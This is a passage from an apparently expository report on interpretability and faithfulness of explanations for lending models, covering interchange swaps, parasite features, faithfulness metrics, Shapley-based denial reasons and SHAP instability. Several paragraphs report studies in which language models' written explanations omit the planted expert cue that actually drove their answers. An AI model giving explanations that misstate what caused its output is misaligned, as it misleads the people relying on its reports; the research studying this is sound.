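A fourth applicant, who earns $8,000 and pays $4,400, brings the number of pairings of base and source to 16, including each applicant with themselves. The ratio network matches the prediction in all 16 pairings (100%) and the limit network in 8 (50%), although the limit network decides all four ordinary applications correctly. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar example, a small network that is right on all four of its possible inputs but scores only 81.25% on swaps.

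Even a perfect score doesn't show that the part carries the ratio, because a part that carried only the verdict "refuse" or "approve" would pass all of these swaps too. A better test uses a case where the ratio and the verdict lead to different predictions. Suppose a lender's limit is 40% for most people but 30% for those with many inquiries. The source has a DTI of 35% and few inquiries, so the lender approves him. The base applicant has a DTI of 55% and many inquiries. If the swapped part carries DTI, she now counts as having 35%, which is still above her 30% limit, and the network should refuse her. If it carries the verdict, the network will approve her.

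Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) set out the theory behind such tests in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They treat the hypothesis as a small causal model, here one in which income and payments determine DTI and DTI determines the decision. This model is a causal abstraction of the network if its variables correspond to parts of the network and intervening on a variable has the same effect as intervening on the corresponding part. Interchange accuracy measures how closely the network meets that condition.

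In trained networks, a variable rarely has its own dedicated neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. The hypothesis was that the network compared the objects in each pair and then compared the two results. Researchers could not match these steps to any groups of neurons. They succeeded after rotating the space formed by a layer's neurons, which amounts to treating weighted combinations of neurons as the variables.

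Geiger and colleagues also set three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use that information for the task, and the state must be capable of being wrong. A probe tests only the first condition. If a network's DTI state held 30% for an applicant whose real ratio was 45%, and the network approved her as a result, we could say the network had misread her DTI.

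Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give an example from a language model. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found a feature for Texas that became active before the model answered. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If they had been wrong about what the feature meant, the swap should have failed. The features came from a substitute model that imitates Claude, but the new answer came from Claude itself.

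### Whether the cause of an answer reaches the explanation

When a language model explains an answer it has already given, it runs a new computation, which may not draw on whatever produced the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested for a connection between the two by introducing a known cause. Small open models answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a sentence saying that a domain expert had concluded in favor of a particular wrong option. In three of the models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Those three models' explanations mentioned the expert between 0.4% and 6.4% of the time.

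Tests that only change the input can establish that omission, but they can't show whether the expert's opinion shapes the explanation without appearing in it or has no influence on it. To find out, Eftekharizadeh had the models explain the same answer while the expert named different options, and intervened on the models' activations.

One test copied activations from the answering run into the explaining run, which shifted the model's predictions for the next word by 0.194 on the study's scale. Activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted them by 0.189. Foreign activations disturb a network whatever they contain, and this disturbance accounts for almost all of the effect, so the shift is little evidence that the cause carries over into the explaining run.

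Another test located the direction in the activations that showed which option the expert had named. The direction recovered this information with scores of 0.94 to 0.97 out of 1. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing it moved the next-word predictions only 0.28% as far as changing the expert's choice in the prompt would have, though this was more than erasing a random direction did. Eftekharizadeh then ran the same procedure with the expert's choices scrambled, so that the resulting direction could not reflect them. This reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, which means most of the apparent success came from the procedure.

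The effect was absent or negligible in two other models. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed when the test swapped the direction instead of erasing it, but the swap altered the activations about three times as much as the scrambled control did. This model also shows that a probe can reveal little about how much a model uses the information the probe detects. The expert's choice was about as easy to read from its activations as from those of the 3B model, yet the expert moved its answers by 30 points, compared with 64 for the 3B model.

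The tests covered only a few places in each network, so these results don't show that explanations are unconnected to their causes. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the tests failed to establish a connection. Some connection seems likely, because changing the expert's choice in the prompt does produce a shift, and the 0.28% is a fraction of that shift. Part of the shift may occur because the expert now contradicts the answer, and the experiment couldn't separate this effect from the effect of the choice itself. In the case of the loan applicant whose religion changed a model's decision, finding his religion in the activations while the model writes its reasons would not show that his religion helped produce those reasons.

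Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, report a stark mismatch between the features that contributed to a model's financial forecasts and the explanations it wrote. In one case from the 2008 crisis, the model wrongly predicted that the interest rate on US Treasury bills would rise, and its explanation was that investors were fleeing to safety. Strengthening a feature linked to quantitative easing, a central bank's large-scale purchases of bonds, reversed the forecast, and the new explanation was based on the central bank's response. The feature can evidently influence both the forecast and the explanation, but this doesn't prove that its weakness caused the original mistake.

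Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are trained to describe a model's activations in English. Training rewards a description if a second network can rebuild the activations from it. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify a state without correctly explaining what it does. If the activations at Lender B record only inquiries, the description "this applicant has a high DTI" might still be enough to rebuild them fairly well for most applicants, because high DTIs usually come with many inquiries. But Anthropic's researchers also checked their examples in other ways. In one test, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of Claude's plan for a rhyme and applied the corresponding change to the activations. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

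*CAuSE* (2025), a method for explaining classifiers in words, instead uses swaps during training. It makes matching interventions on the classifier and a second network, then penalizes differences between their outputs.

### Swaps that take a route of their own

A swap can produce the predicted decision through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Suppose Lender B's network computes two internal numbers. One is 1 for a high DTI and −1 for a low one, and nothing later in the network depends on it. The other is 0.5 for many inquiries and −0.5 for few, and the network denies any applicant for whom this number is positive. A researcher uses software to search for a combination of activations that encodes DTI, and the software selects the sum of the two numbers.

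Dana's numbers are 1 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5. The source applicant has a low DTI and many inquiries, so her numbers are −1 and 0.5, which add up to −0.5. The swap gives Dana the source's sum by lowering each of her numbers by 1, to 0 and −0.5. The network now approves her, as the DTI hypothesis predicts, although its decisions have never depended on DTI.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, call such a combination a parasite feature and show that real models contain them. The right combination could make it seem that a language model chose between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject was a man or a woman. Anyone who knows English would reject that explanation, but a more plausible one could mislead people, such as the hypothesis that Llama 3.1 8B keeps track of whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. Sutter and colleagues found a combination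 that changed the sums as they would if this were true, then erased the two dimensions it occupied. The model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before, so it apparently did not need those dimensions, though they caution that networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

Other researchers had raised a narrower version of this objection, about swaps that rely on directions the rest of the network ignores. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may partly overlap with such directions, so relying on them doesn't make a result spurious. That seems right, and it means each case needs further checks. One is to erase the state. Another is to look at the system's ordinary decisions, which would have been enough at Lender B, because B also refuses the source applicant despite her low DTI.

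A part can play a role even when swapping it alone doesn't change the decision. If the strict lender's network carries DTI and inquiries in separate parts, swapping either part alone leaves Dana refused, because her other problem is still enough to refuse her. She is approved only when both are swapped. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) examines a related problem in three language models: one part's effect may depend on another part it feeds into. Intervening on both parts at once made the predicted interaction more than ten times as visible in 171 of 185 runs.

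### Mappings that fit any hypothesis

Software that searches for a hypothesis's variables inside a network needs a mapping between the two, and a more flexible mapping makes a match easier to find. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm. Roughly speaking, if the activations still reflect everything in the application, the mapping can calculate the DTI itself. After a swap, it can convert the result into activations that produce the predicted decision. The match can then be mistaken for evidence that the network calculates the DTI, when the mapping is doing so.

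One experiment used untrained language models with random weights. The task was to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something, which these models can't do. Flexible mappings still reached an interchange accuracy of 100%.

The usual reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. Geiger and colleagues note that simple mappings have worked for many tasks, and that nobody had yet found a variable in a trained large language model that required a more complicated one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues think the evidence for more complicated encodings is growing. If they are right, a strict limit would miss real variables. A limit also doesn't exclude every false match, since the mappings used to find the parasite features were only slightly more flexible than rotations.

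Controls are a better safeguard than a rule about mappings. A researcher who reports 95% accuracy for a DTI hypothesis should run the same search on an untrained copy of the network, and again with the applicants' DTIs scrambled. If those searches also reach 95%, the original score is almost no evidence of how the lender's model works.

### Experiments on lending decisions

No published study appears to have swapped a debt-to-income (DTI) state inside a model that decides on loans. A scorecard doesn't need such a test, because anyone with the formula can see what it calculates. Researchers have intervened on language models' activations during lending decisions, but they were looking for the influence of race.

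In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with White names. Its activations still differed between the two groups, so Tripathy and Buckmann took the average difference, multiplied it by up to 40, and added it to the activations for 32 approved applicants with White names. The largest additions to the network's middle layers turned almost all these approvals into refusals. The reverse change rarely turned refusals of applicants with Black names into approvals.

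As a placebo, the researchers repeated the experiment using differences between names from the same racial group, which reversed far fewer decisions. But those differences were much smaller, so multiplying them by the same number produced a smaller change. The comparison would be more convincing if the changes were the same size. Still, the experiment shows that the model could refuse people because of this signal, though its ordinary decisions hardly depended on the names. A letter that gave race as the reason for one of those ordinary refusals would probably be false. The applications listed income but no debt payments, so the researchers could not have looked for DTI in the network.

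*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found models whose loan recommendations differed by race. Intervening on the models' activations reduced the average gap in loan terms between white and Black applicants by about a third.

Banks' own models mostly use tabular data, and the closest experiment on such a model used no credit data. Anderson and colleagues studied how TabPFN, a network for tabular data, predicts reoffending and childhood urinary infections. Disabling the layer that seemed most responsible for the effect of race removed only 1.6% of that effect. They then shifted that layer's activations away from the direction associated with race, which reduced the effect in seven of eight tests and increased it in the other. Since they compared the results only with the unaltered model, shifting the activations in an unrelated direction might have worked as well.

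## Why measures of faithfulness disagree

An auditor can also score an explanation without examining the model's internals, by changing some inputs and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Researchers have proposed many formulas for this score, and the formulas often disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) reports this disagreement for models that classify tabular data, the kind most lenders use. Some of the formulas may measure faithfulness badly, or the formulas may measure different properties that are all called faithfulness.

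### Two letters about the same refusal

Omar, another invented applicant, has four problems in his file: a short credit history, high utilization (he has borrowed most of what his cards allow), a delinquency (a late payment) and many recent inquiries. His lender's model comes from an example by Shanklin and colleagues. A short history and high utilization together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything without the other. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

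Let the score *s*(*x*) be the log-odds for a file *x* minus the log-odds for an approved applicant with none of these problems. Omar's score is 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5. A tester removes a problem by overwriting its field with the approved applicant's value.

Suppose the letter has room for two reasons, and call that pair *R*. Two common measures, both from research on text classifiers, are

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

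sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R*)

Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the tester removes the cited problems, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when the tester keeps only the cited problems, so lower is better, despite the name.

| Reasons in the letter | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
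| Delinquency and inquiries | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Delinquency and utilization | 2.5 | 7 | 3 | 6.5 |

The letter citing utilization does better on comprehensiveness because fixing Omar's utilization also cancels the effect of his short history, while the letter citing inquiries does better on sufficiency because high utilization adds nothing by itself. Every number in the table is exact, so measurement error can't explain the disagreement.

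The measures disagree because history and utilization interact. On a scorecard, where each factor has its own points, comprehensiveness and sufficiency always add up to the applicant's whole gap. If one letter does better than another for the same applicant on one measure, it must therefore do better on the other measure too.

### Predicting what a change will do

Some explanations give a number for each input, and a tester can treat those numbers as predictions. Infidelity is the average squared error of the predictions:

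infidelity = E<sub>*I*</sub>[(φ · *I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²]

Here *I* is a change to the file, φ · *I* is the fall in the score predicted from the explanation's numbers φ, and the square brackets contain the actual fall. Lower values of the measure are better.

Infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, depending on which changes the tester makes. Omar's Shapley values split the joint effect of history and utilization equally, giving 2 to each, with 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. The effects of fixing each problem alone are 4 for history, 4 for utilization, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. If the tester removes one problem at a time, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 2 and the single effects have 0. If the tester tries all 15 combinations of problems equally often, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 2.1 and the single effects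 have 4.3, because the single effects predict a fall of 8 from fixing history and utilization together when the real fall is 4.

A related measure, faithfulness correlation, replaces random groups of inputs and correlates the predicted falls in the model's output with the actual falls. It ignores scale, so attributions that are all ten times too large can still get a perfect score.

Other measures use only the order in which an explanation ranks the inputs. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) removes the top-ranked input, then the top two, and so on up to *L*, and averages the falls:

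AOPC = [1 / (*L* + 1)] × Σ<sub>*k*=0…*L*</sub> [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without the top *k*)]

The prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds random noise to the top *k* inputs, and the prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) adds it to all the others. Both measure the average of |*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′)|, where *x*′ is the noisy file. A faithful explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU.

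Dana's long credit history counted in her favor at the scorecard lender, so adding noise to that field would change her score. Because PGI uses the absolute value of the change, a denial letter that wrongly gave her long history as a reason for refusing her could do fairly well on PGI. It would do badly on comprehensiveness, because removing the long history makes her look riskier.

Sarpong and Commey list a further test, which checks whether an explanation's numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and the baseline output. They note that methods whose numbers add up by design pass it trivially. For example, conditional Shapley values pass even when they credit an input the model never used.

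### Three choices inside each measure

Shanklin and colleagues write eight of these measures in a single form:

faithfulness = 𝒜<sub>ω∼ν</sub>[ℓ(ω; *s*)]

The distribution ν determines which altered files ω the tester compares with the real one. The rule ℓ defines a good response from the model, and therefore how the explanation is interpreted. 𝒜 combines the results, usually as an average and sometimes as a correlation. In Omar's case, comprehensiveness tests whether his score depends on the problems cited in the letter, while sufficiency tests whether those problems are enough to keep the score high. The phrase "delinquency and utilization" can be interpreted either way.

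They also prove that three measures can all disagree at once. In a model with four inputs, where adding an input never lowers the score, they compare three explanations of one output. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different explanation first.

From this they argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation has to be accurate about the model, but nobody can check its accuracy before deciding what it claims. A list of inputs doesn't settle that, and neither do numbers, which a reader might take as predictions, a ranking or just a way to pick the top few inputs. Each measure's formula defines a different quantity, so better measurement wouldn't make the measures agree. Shanklin and colleagues think the tester should justify the choice of measure by what the explanation is for.

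This is convincing for the measures they cover, but they find that all eight share one standard of accuracy partly because of how they chose the measures. Their form includes only measures that compare the model's scores on different inputs. None of the eight would satisfy someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the steps inside the model. For example, the strict lender's two programs would get identical results on all eight, even though one of them stops checking after finding a high DTI.

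### The reasons Wells Fargo's method would pick

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a method from researchers at Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. The method compares a refused applicant with an approved one, uses Shapley values to divide the gap in their log-odds among the features, and reports the features with the largest shares. Omar's shares are 3 for delinquency, 2.5 for inquiries, and 2 each for history and utilization, so the two reasons in his letter would be delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting his utilization alone would lower his score by 4, more than correcting either of those problems. If a card company had reported his credit limit wrongly and made his utilization look high, he would have no reason to check it based on the letter.

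Shanklin and colleagues show that choosing the largest shares amounts to choosing the letter that scores highest on a version of faithfulness correlation:

Corr(*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *D*), |*N* ∩ *D*| / *k*)

*N* is the set of *k* reasons in the letter. The tester draws a random group of factors, *D*, using weights from the Shapley formula, and replaces their values with the reference applicant's. A letter rates well if the applicant's score falls further when *D* contains more of the cited reasons. The bank's letter always gets the top rating on this measure, so a bank would learn nothing by using the measure to check its letters.

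Splitting the joint effect avoids counting the same 4 points twice. If history and utilization each got the full 4, the four contributions would add up to 13.5, although the gap is only 9.5. But this argument supports the bank's ranking only if a "principal reason" means a factor with a large share of the responsibility. Regulation B requires accurate principal reasons but has no rule for dividing an effect that two factors produce together.

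Shanklin and colleagues argue against splitting because the letters are supposed to teach people what to improve and which mistakes to look for. Both purposes favor telling Omar about his utilization.

Ranking problems by the effect of fixing each one alone doesn't always work, though. At the strict lender, fixing either of Dana's problems alone changes nothing, so both would score zero. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave open how to treat interactions. They also leave for later work whether a correlation is the right way to judge a letter.

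The problem is smaller when a letter has room for more reasons, since four would cover everything in Omar's file. Nair and colleagues also advise treating highly correlated inputs as one factor, and if the bank grouped history with utilization, the pair would get the full 4 and rank first. If the letter is short and the inputs have no natural grouping, a lender could compute both rankings and include the top reason from each. For Omar, those reasons would be delinquency and either history or utilization, and utilization is the one he can do something about.

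### Which approved applicant?

The shares also depend on the reference applicant. Nair and colleagues allow any approved profile, but their worked example uses a strong one, at the 75th percentile of each input, with a default probability of 1.6%. The lender in the example refuses applicants above 25%, and one refused applicant is at 29.4%. Her log-odds of default are 3.24 above the reference but only 0.22 above the approval threshold. About 93% of the gap that the method divides is therefore between the threshold and the reference, where the lender would already approve her.

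After grouping related inputs, the method attributes 59% of the gap between her and an excellent applicant to her short credit history and 36% to her inquiries. Inquiries account for 1.17 of that gap, about five times the total improvement she needed. But she could easily conclude from the percentages that she has to fix both.

Shanklin and colleagues favor a reference close to the approval line, which would show more directly where she fell short. Nair and colleagues had considered using the closest point on the line but saw two problems. The line is itself an estimate, and a reference that changes from person to person is hard to explain to customers. Lenders can reduce the first problem by averaging over many people who narrowly passed. The second seems a poor reason to compare everyone with someone few of them resemble.

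Comparing a refused applicant with people near the approval line still doesn't determine the main reason for the refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records, refused the riskiest 20% of applicants and compared each with 50 people who had barely passed, chosen either at random or because the model treated them as most similar to the applicant. Switching from random to similar people changed the main reason for 32% of refusals. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, which they had written, changed it for only about 7%.

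One applicant had recently fallen more than 90 days behind on an account and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The randomly chosen people also used 53% of their credit on average, but only about half of them had any delinquency, so delinquency was by far the main reason for her denial in that comparison. The similar people had all been delinquent but used only 27% of their credit, so her card borrowing became the main reason. Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo method, and Burakov picked this case because the change between the two comparisons was unusually large.

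Both answers are correct. Her late payments stand out when she is compared with people who narrowly pass, and her borrowing stands out when she is compared with people who pass despite late payments. The second comparison seems more useful to someone who cannot undo a late payment. But it can rank a serious problem low just because the comparison group shares it, and a lender could play down a particular reason by choosing a group that shares it.

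### Faulty measures

Many researchers have concluded, more harshly, that the measures themselves are unreliable. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed methods that psychologists use to check personality and ability tests. They applied AOPC and another measure to explanations of an image classifier, and found that each measure often ranked the explanation methods inconsistently from one image to the next. The results also depended on small decisions, such as whether the tester replaced a pixel with an average color or a random one. They also concluded that the measures weren't capturing the same notion of fidelity, which fits Shanklin and colleagues' account, but unstable rankings within a single measure are a separate problem.

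Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested four measures on models whose correct explanations were known. They trained decision trees on pictures of simple shapes, so the correct explanation of each output was the list of pixels the tree had checked. Two measures that correlate an explanation's numbers with changes in the output should have given 1 but averaged 0.79 and 0.78. A version of AOPC averaged 0.22. Infidelity, which should have been 0, averaged 6. When the shapes appeared on textured backgrounds instead of black ones, the two correlations fell to 0.30 and 0.49, and average infidelity rose to 86 million. The paper concludes that none of the measures is reliable enough for real use.

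Part of this result may come from testing the explanations for something they were not designed to provide. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues weighted each pixel by a criterion that trees use in training to choose their questions, and those weights don't predict how far a particular output will move. The explanations listed the right pixels, but infidelity tests the weights. There is also no reason why a perfect explanation should make the output fall by exactly 1, which is what they expected of AOPC.

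The deterioration on textured backgrounds is a more serious problem. Blacking out part of a textured picture creates an image unlike any in the training data, and a model's response to it may have little to do with how it handles normal pictures. The same problem could arise with a credit file whose DTI contradicts its income and payments. The effect should be smaller for credit models, because they have far fewer inputs than a picture has pixels and a tester can replace related fields together, but an experiment on images can't show how much smaller.

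A measure can also favor explanations that remove more information. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) criticizes comprehensiveness and sufficiency for this, and proposes adjusting for how much information each explanation removes. In a denial letter, "credit history" might cover ten fields and "recent inquiries" only one. Removing ten fields will usually change the model's score more, so vague reasons could be rated more faithful than specific ones.

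Faithfulness scores also depend on the data. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared three explanation methods, including SHAP, on 32 datasets. The complexity of the dataset and the distribution of its inputs seemed to affect the quality scores most. A lender may therefore report a higher faithfulness score than a competitor simply because its data is easier.

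Agreement between measures isn't always strong evidence of faithfulness either. According to *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), measures that work in similar ways tend to rank explanation methods similarly. If three measures all remove the top-ranked inputs step by step, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measures.

One way to separate bad measures from good ones is to try them where the right answer is known. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a measure's diagnosticity as

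*D*(*F*) = P(*F* ranks *u* above *v* | *u* is more faithful than *v*)

Random guessing would be right half of the time. The study used random numbers as the less faithful explanations, which makes the test easy. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) sets a harder test by editing the facts stored in a language model. One copy is edited to give Berlin as the capital of France, and another to give London. Both copies answer "no" to the same question, but for different reasons, so each copy's reason is a plausible but unfaithful explanation of the other's answer.

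Tests like these can identify a measure that ranks a made-up reason above a real one, but they can't determine which of Omar's two letters is more faithful, because that requires first deciding what the letters claim. The harsh reading is therefore right about measures that give unstable results or rely on impossible inputs, but not every disagreement between measures is a fault.

### What a good score supports

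None of these measures tests all three claims that a reader might find in "your debt-to-income ratio is too high". Most of them test some version of the claim about the model, and the versions differ:

| Measure | What a good score supports |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, one reason | Changing this input lowers the score |
| Comprehensiveness or AOPC, several reasons | Changing them together lowers the score, though some may do nothing |
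| Sufficiency | These inputs are enough to keep the score high |
| Infidelity, faithfulness correlation | The numbers predict or track the effects of the changes tested |
| PGI | The score responds to these inputs, in one direction or the other |
| PGU | The score hardly responds to the inputs left out |

Only comprehensiveness measured with a single reason matches the claim a letter normally makes about the model. With two reasons, Lender B could cite DTI and inquiries and get an excellent score, because removing both reverses the refusal, even though the reversal is due entirely to the inquiries. Sufficiency can also mislead, because correcting a reason that was enough for a refusal may not reverse it, as at the strict lender.

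Comprehensiveness can also provide some information about an applicant's options if the tester uses values the applicant could reach and checks whether the score crosses the approval line. Omar could pay down his cards, but he can't give himself a longer credit history by next month. Even with reachable values, the test misses side effects, such as the credit inquiry that comes with a consolidation loan.

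The claim about the world is out of reach for every measure in the table, because none of them uses information about who repaid. Sudjianto and Burakov study a quantity that does, called conditional weight of evidence:

*W* = logit P(default | whole file) − logit P(default | file without this input)

Logit converts a probability to log-odds. If people who match an applicant on every other detail default 10% of the time, and those who also match on card borrowing default 20% of the time, the odds grow by a factor of 2.25 and *W* is 0.81. If a file records the same delinquency twice, each record gets a *W* of zero, because the other already contains the information. Sudjianto and Burakov say that *W* is not a reason for a denial notice. *W* also isn't evidence of causation, since a proxy can have a high *W*.

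## What tests on credit models show, and a test that would separate the two lenders

Omar's refusal is easy to analyze because only four inputs matter. A model trained on full credit reports can have hundreds of inputs, many of them nearly duplicates. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested how well commercial and free software explains models of that size. The Stanford researchers worked with FinRegLab, a nonprofit that studies financial technology. They knew of no other independent public test of commercial tools against US lending rules.

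### Four reasons for each refusal

The data came from a national credit bureau and covered people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The researchers trained the models on roughly half of the about 650,000 records and tested them on the other half. Each record had 652 inputs, including late payments, balances and recent inquiries. The researchers left out income, so none of the models could use a debt-to-income ratio.

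They trained two simple models on 44 inputs each, a logistic regression and a small neural network. They also trained two complex models on all 652 inputs, a larger neural network and an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The complex models predicted defaults better. Given one person who defaulted and one who didn't, the XGBoost model assigned the defaulter the higher risk 87% of the time, compared with 82% for the logistic regression.

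The researchers counted anyone with a predicted risk above 10% as refused, which is the threshold Dana's lender uses. They then drew a sample of 3,000 refused applicants. Five companies used their tools to pick four inputs as the reasons for each refusal, and the researchers did the same with four free tools. Six of the nine tools used SHAP. The other three used LIME, which fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs for files similar to the applicant's.

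Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers relied on two indirect tests. In the first, they found another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four cited inputs, and checked whether the model refused that person too. In the second, they changed the four inputs in the applicant's favor and measured how far the predicted risk fell. These were the average results for the complex models:

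| How the four inputs were chosen | Matching applicants approved | Change in predicted risk | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | none | 2% |

Two more tools used SHAP but ranked inputs by the size of their effect, whether it raised or lowered the risk. The complex models approved about 19% of the applicants who matched on those inputs. Ranking this way can list a strength as a reason for denial. At the scorecard lender, for example, Dana's long credit history would tie with her card balances for third place.

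### Matching applicants and changing their files

A reason can do well on the matching test just by being correlated with denial. Suppose Lender B cites Dana's high DTI. B approves half of all applicants but only 20% of those with a high DTI, so it refuses 80% of the people who match Dana on DTI, compared with 50% of people picked at random. DTI would therefore look like a good reason even though B ignores it.

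Changing the inputs is a better test, and Blattner and colleagues made it stricter. For each cited input, they also tried changing the most closely correlated input instead. If the cited input matters only because it is correlated with the other, changing the other should have at least as much effect. A letter from Lender B citing DTI would fail this test, because lowering Dana's DTI does nothing, while lowering her inquiries gets her approved. With the complex models, changing the inputs cited by the four SHAP tools in the table always worked better than changing the correlated inputs. For the LIME tools, this was true only 56% of the time.

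The logistic regression approved 18% of the applicants who matched on LIME's inputs and 9% of those who matched on the inputs from the same four SHAP tools, so SHAP did better on that test. LIME did better on the other test, where changing its inputs cut the predicted risk by 12 points on average, compared with 7 for SHAP's.

Changing the four inputs cited by even the best tool reversed only 15% of the complex models' refusals. Some applicants were far above the threshold, and any one of several hundred inputs usually has a small effect. The researchers also kept the changes within the range found in the data. They think the cited inputs would have more effect if correlated inputs changed with them. That is plausible, but each cited input would then stand for a group of correlated inputs, and an applicant who fixed only the four things listed in her letter would usually still be refused.

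### A year to get approved

The researchers also asked companies to find changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, the companies proposed an average of eight changes per person, which got 80% of applicants approved. For the XGBoost model, they proposed an average of 62, which got only 36% approved.

The tools varied widely around these averages. One proposed an average of 235 changes per applicant and got 98% of applicants approved by the XGBoost model. The least successful tool proposed four and got 7% approved. About a quarter of all changes proposed for this model were outside the range the researchers had observed over a year.

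The plans also had little in common with the reasons for refusal. For the complex models, the two typically shared one input out of four, and for more than a third of applicants they shared none. An accurate list of what counted against an applicant can therefore be a poor guide to what she should do next.

All of these approvals came from editing files, so Blattner and colleagues' test of practical advice was still a test of the claim about the model. They point out that a person told to reduce her card balances might take out a personal loan to do it, which would worsen another input. They conclude that predicting the result of a real change requires causal knowledge that the data alone can't provide.

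### Reasons that change between runs

When two of the better SHAP tools explained the same refusal by the same complex model, their explanations shared an average of 1.8 of the four inputs. The average rose to 2.25 when inputs of the same kind, such as two measures of loan balances, were counted as matches. Blattner and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the large number of closely related inputs.

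Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found that a single tool can give different explanations of the same decision. SHAP fills in unknown fields from a sample of past applicants, and a new sample can produce different values. In their example, they explained the same German loan denial twice, using the same model, which was highly confident in its prediction. The top three inputs in the first run were the loan amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In the second run, they were savings, the checking account and credit history.

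At the lenient lender, which refuses only people with both problems, the order of the reasons can depend on the sample used in the calculation. Dana's DTI and inquiries each get 0.3 when the calculation uses everyone, and each is the only problem for 10% of the population. But a sample of 100 might include 12 people whose only problem is inquiries and 8 whose only problem is DTI. If another 40 people in the sample have both problems, DTI gets 0.32 and inquiries get 0.28. A sample with the opposite imbalance would put inquiries first in Dana's letter instead of DTI.

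Repeating the calculation would reveal the problem, but it takes time. One run for 9,000 applicants, with a sample of 100, took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. When they replaced the sample with a summary made of typical profiles, the runs agreed more closely. But the results could differ sharply from those based on all the training data, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that the reasons are right.

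Retraining the model is another source of variation. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on data from 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. For each model, they ranked 79 inputs by total SHAP value. Agreement among the rankings was 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The credit limit came first in 96 of the 100 models, but one input from the middle of the list took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

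These rankings cover all the accounts together, so they could stay the same while the reasons for individual refusals changed. Some of the agreement also comes from inputs that were bound to rank low. For example, the input that came last in every model recorded whether a payment was eight months late in one particular month, which was true of only two accounts.

Different types of model agree much less. In Blattner and colleagues' study, the reasons that the better SHAP tools produced for the same applicant overlapped by only 30% between the XGBoost model and the large neural network. The researchers don't treat this as a failure, because the models may have learned different patterns. Lenders A and B should give Dana different reasons too.

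### Grouping inputs before dividing the score

Newer methods for boosted models, the family that includes XGBoost, can group related inputs before dividing the score. Sudjianto and Burakov treat the limit, balance and utilization of a person's credit cards as one block, because the balance and limit determine the utilization. When they compare a refused applicant with someone who passed, they swap whole blocks between the two files, so the utilization always matches the balance and limit. Six blocks have only 64 combinations, so they can calculate each block's share exactly. Adding up shares calculated for individual inputs generally gives a different answer.

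When utilization, balance and limit are grouped, a large share for the group doesn't show which of them to cite, so the person writing the letter still has to decide.

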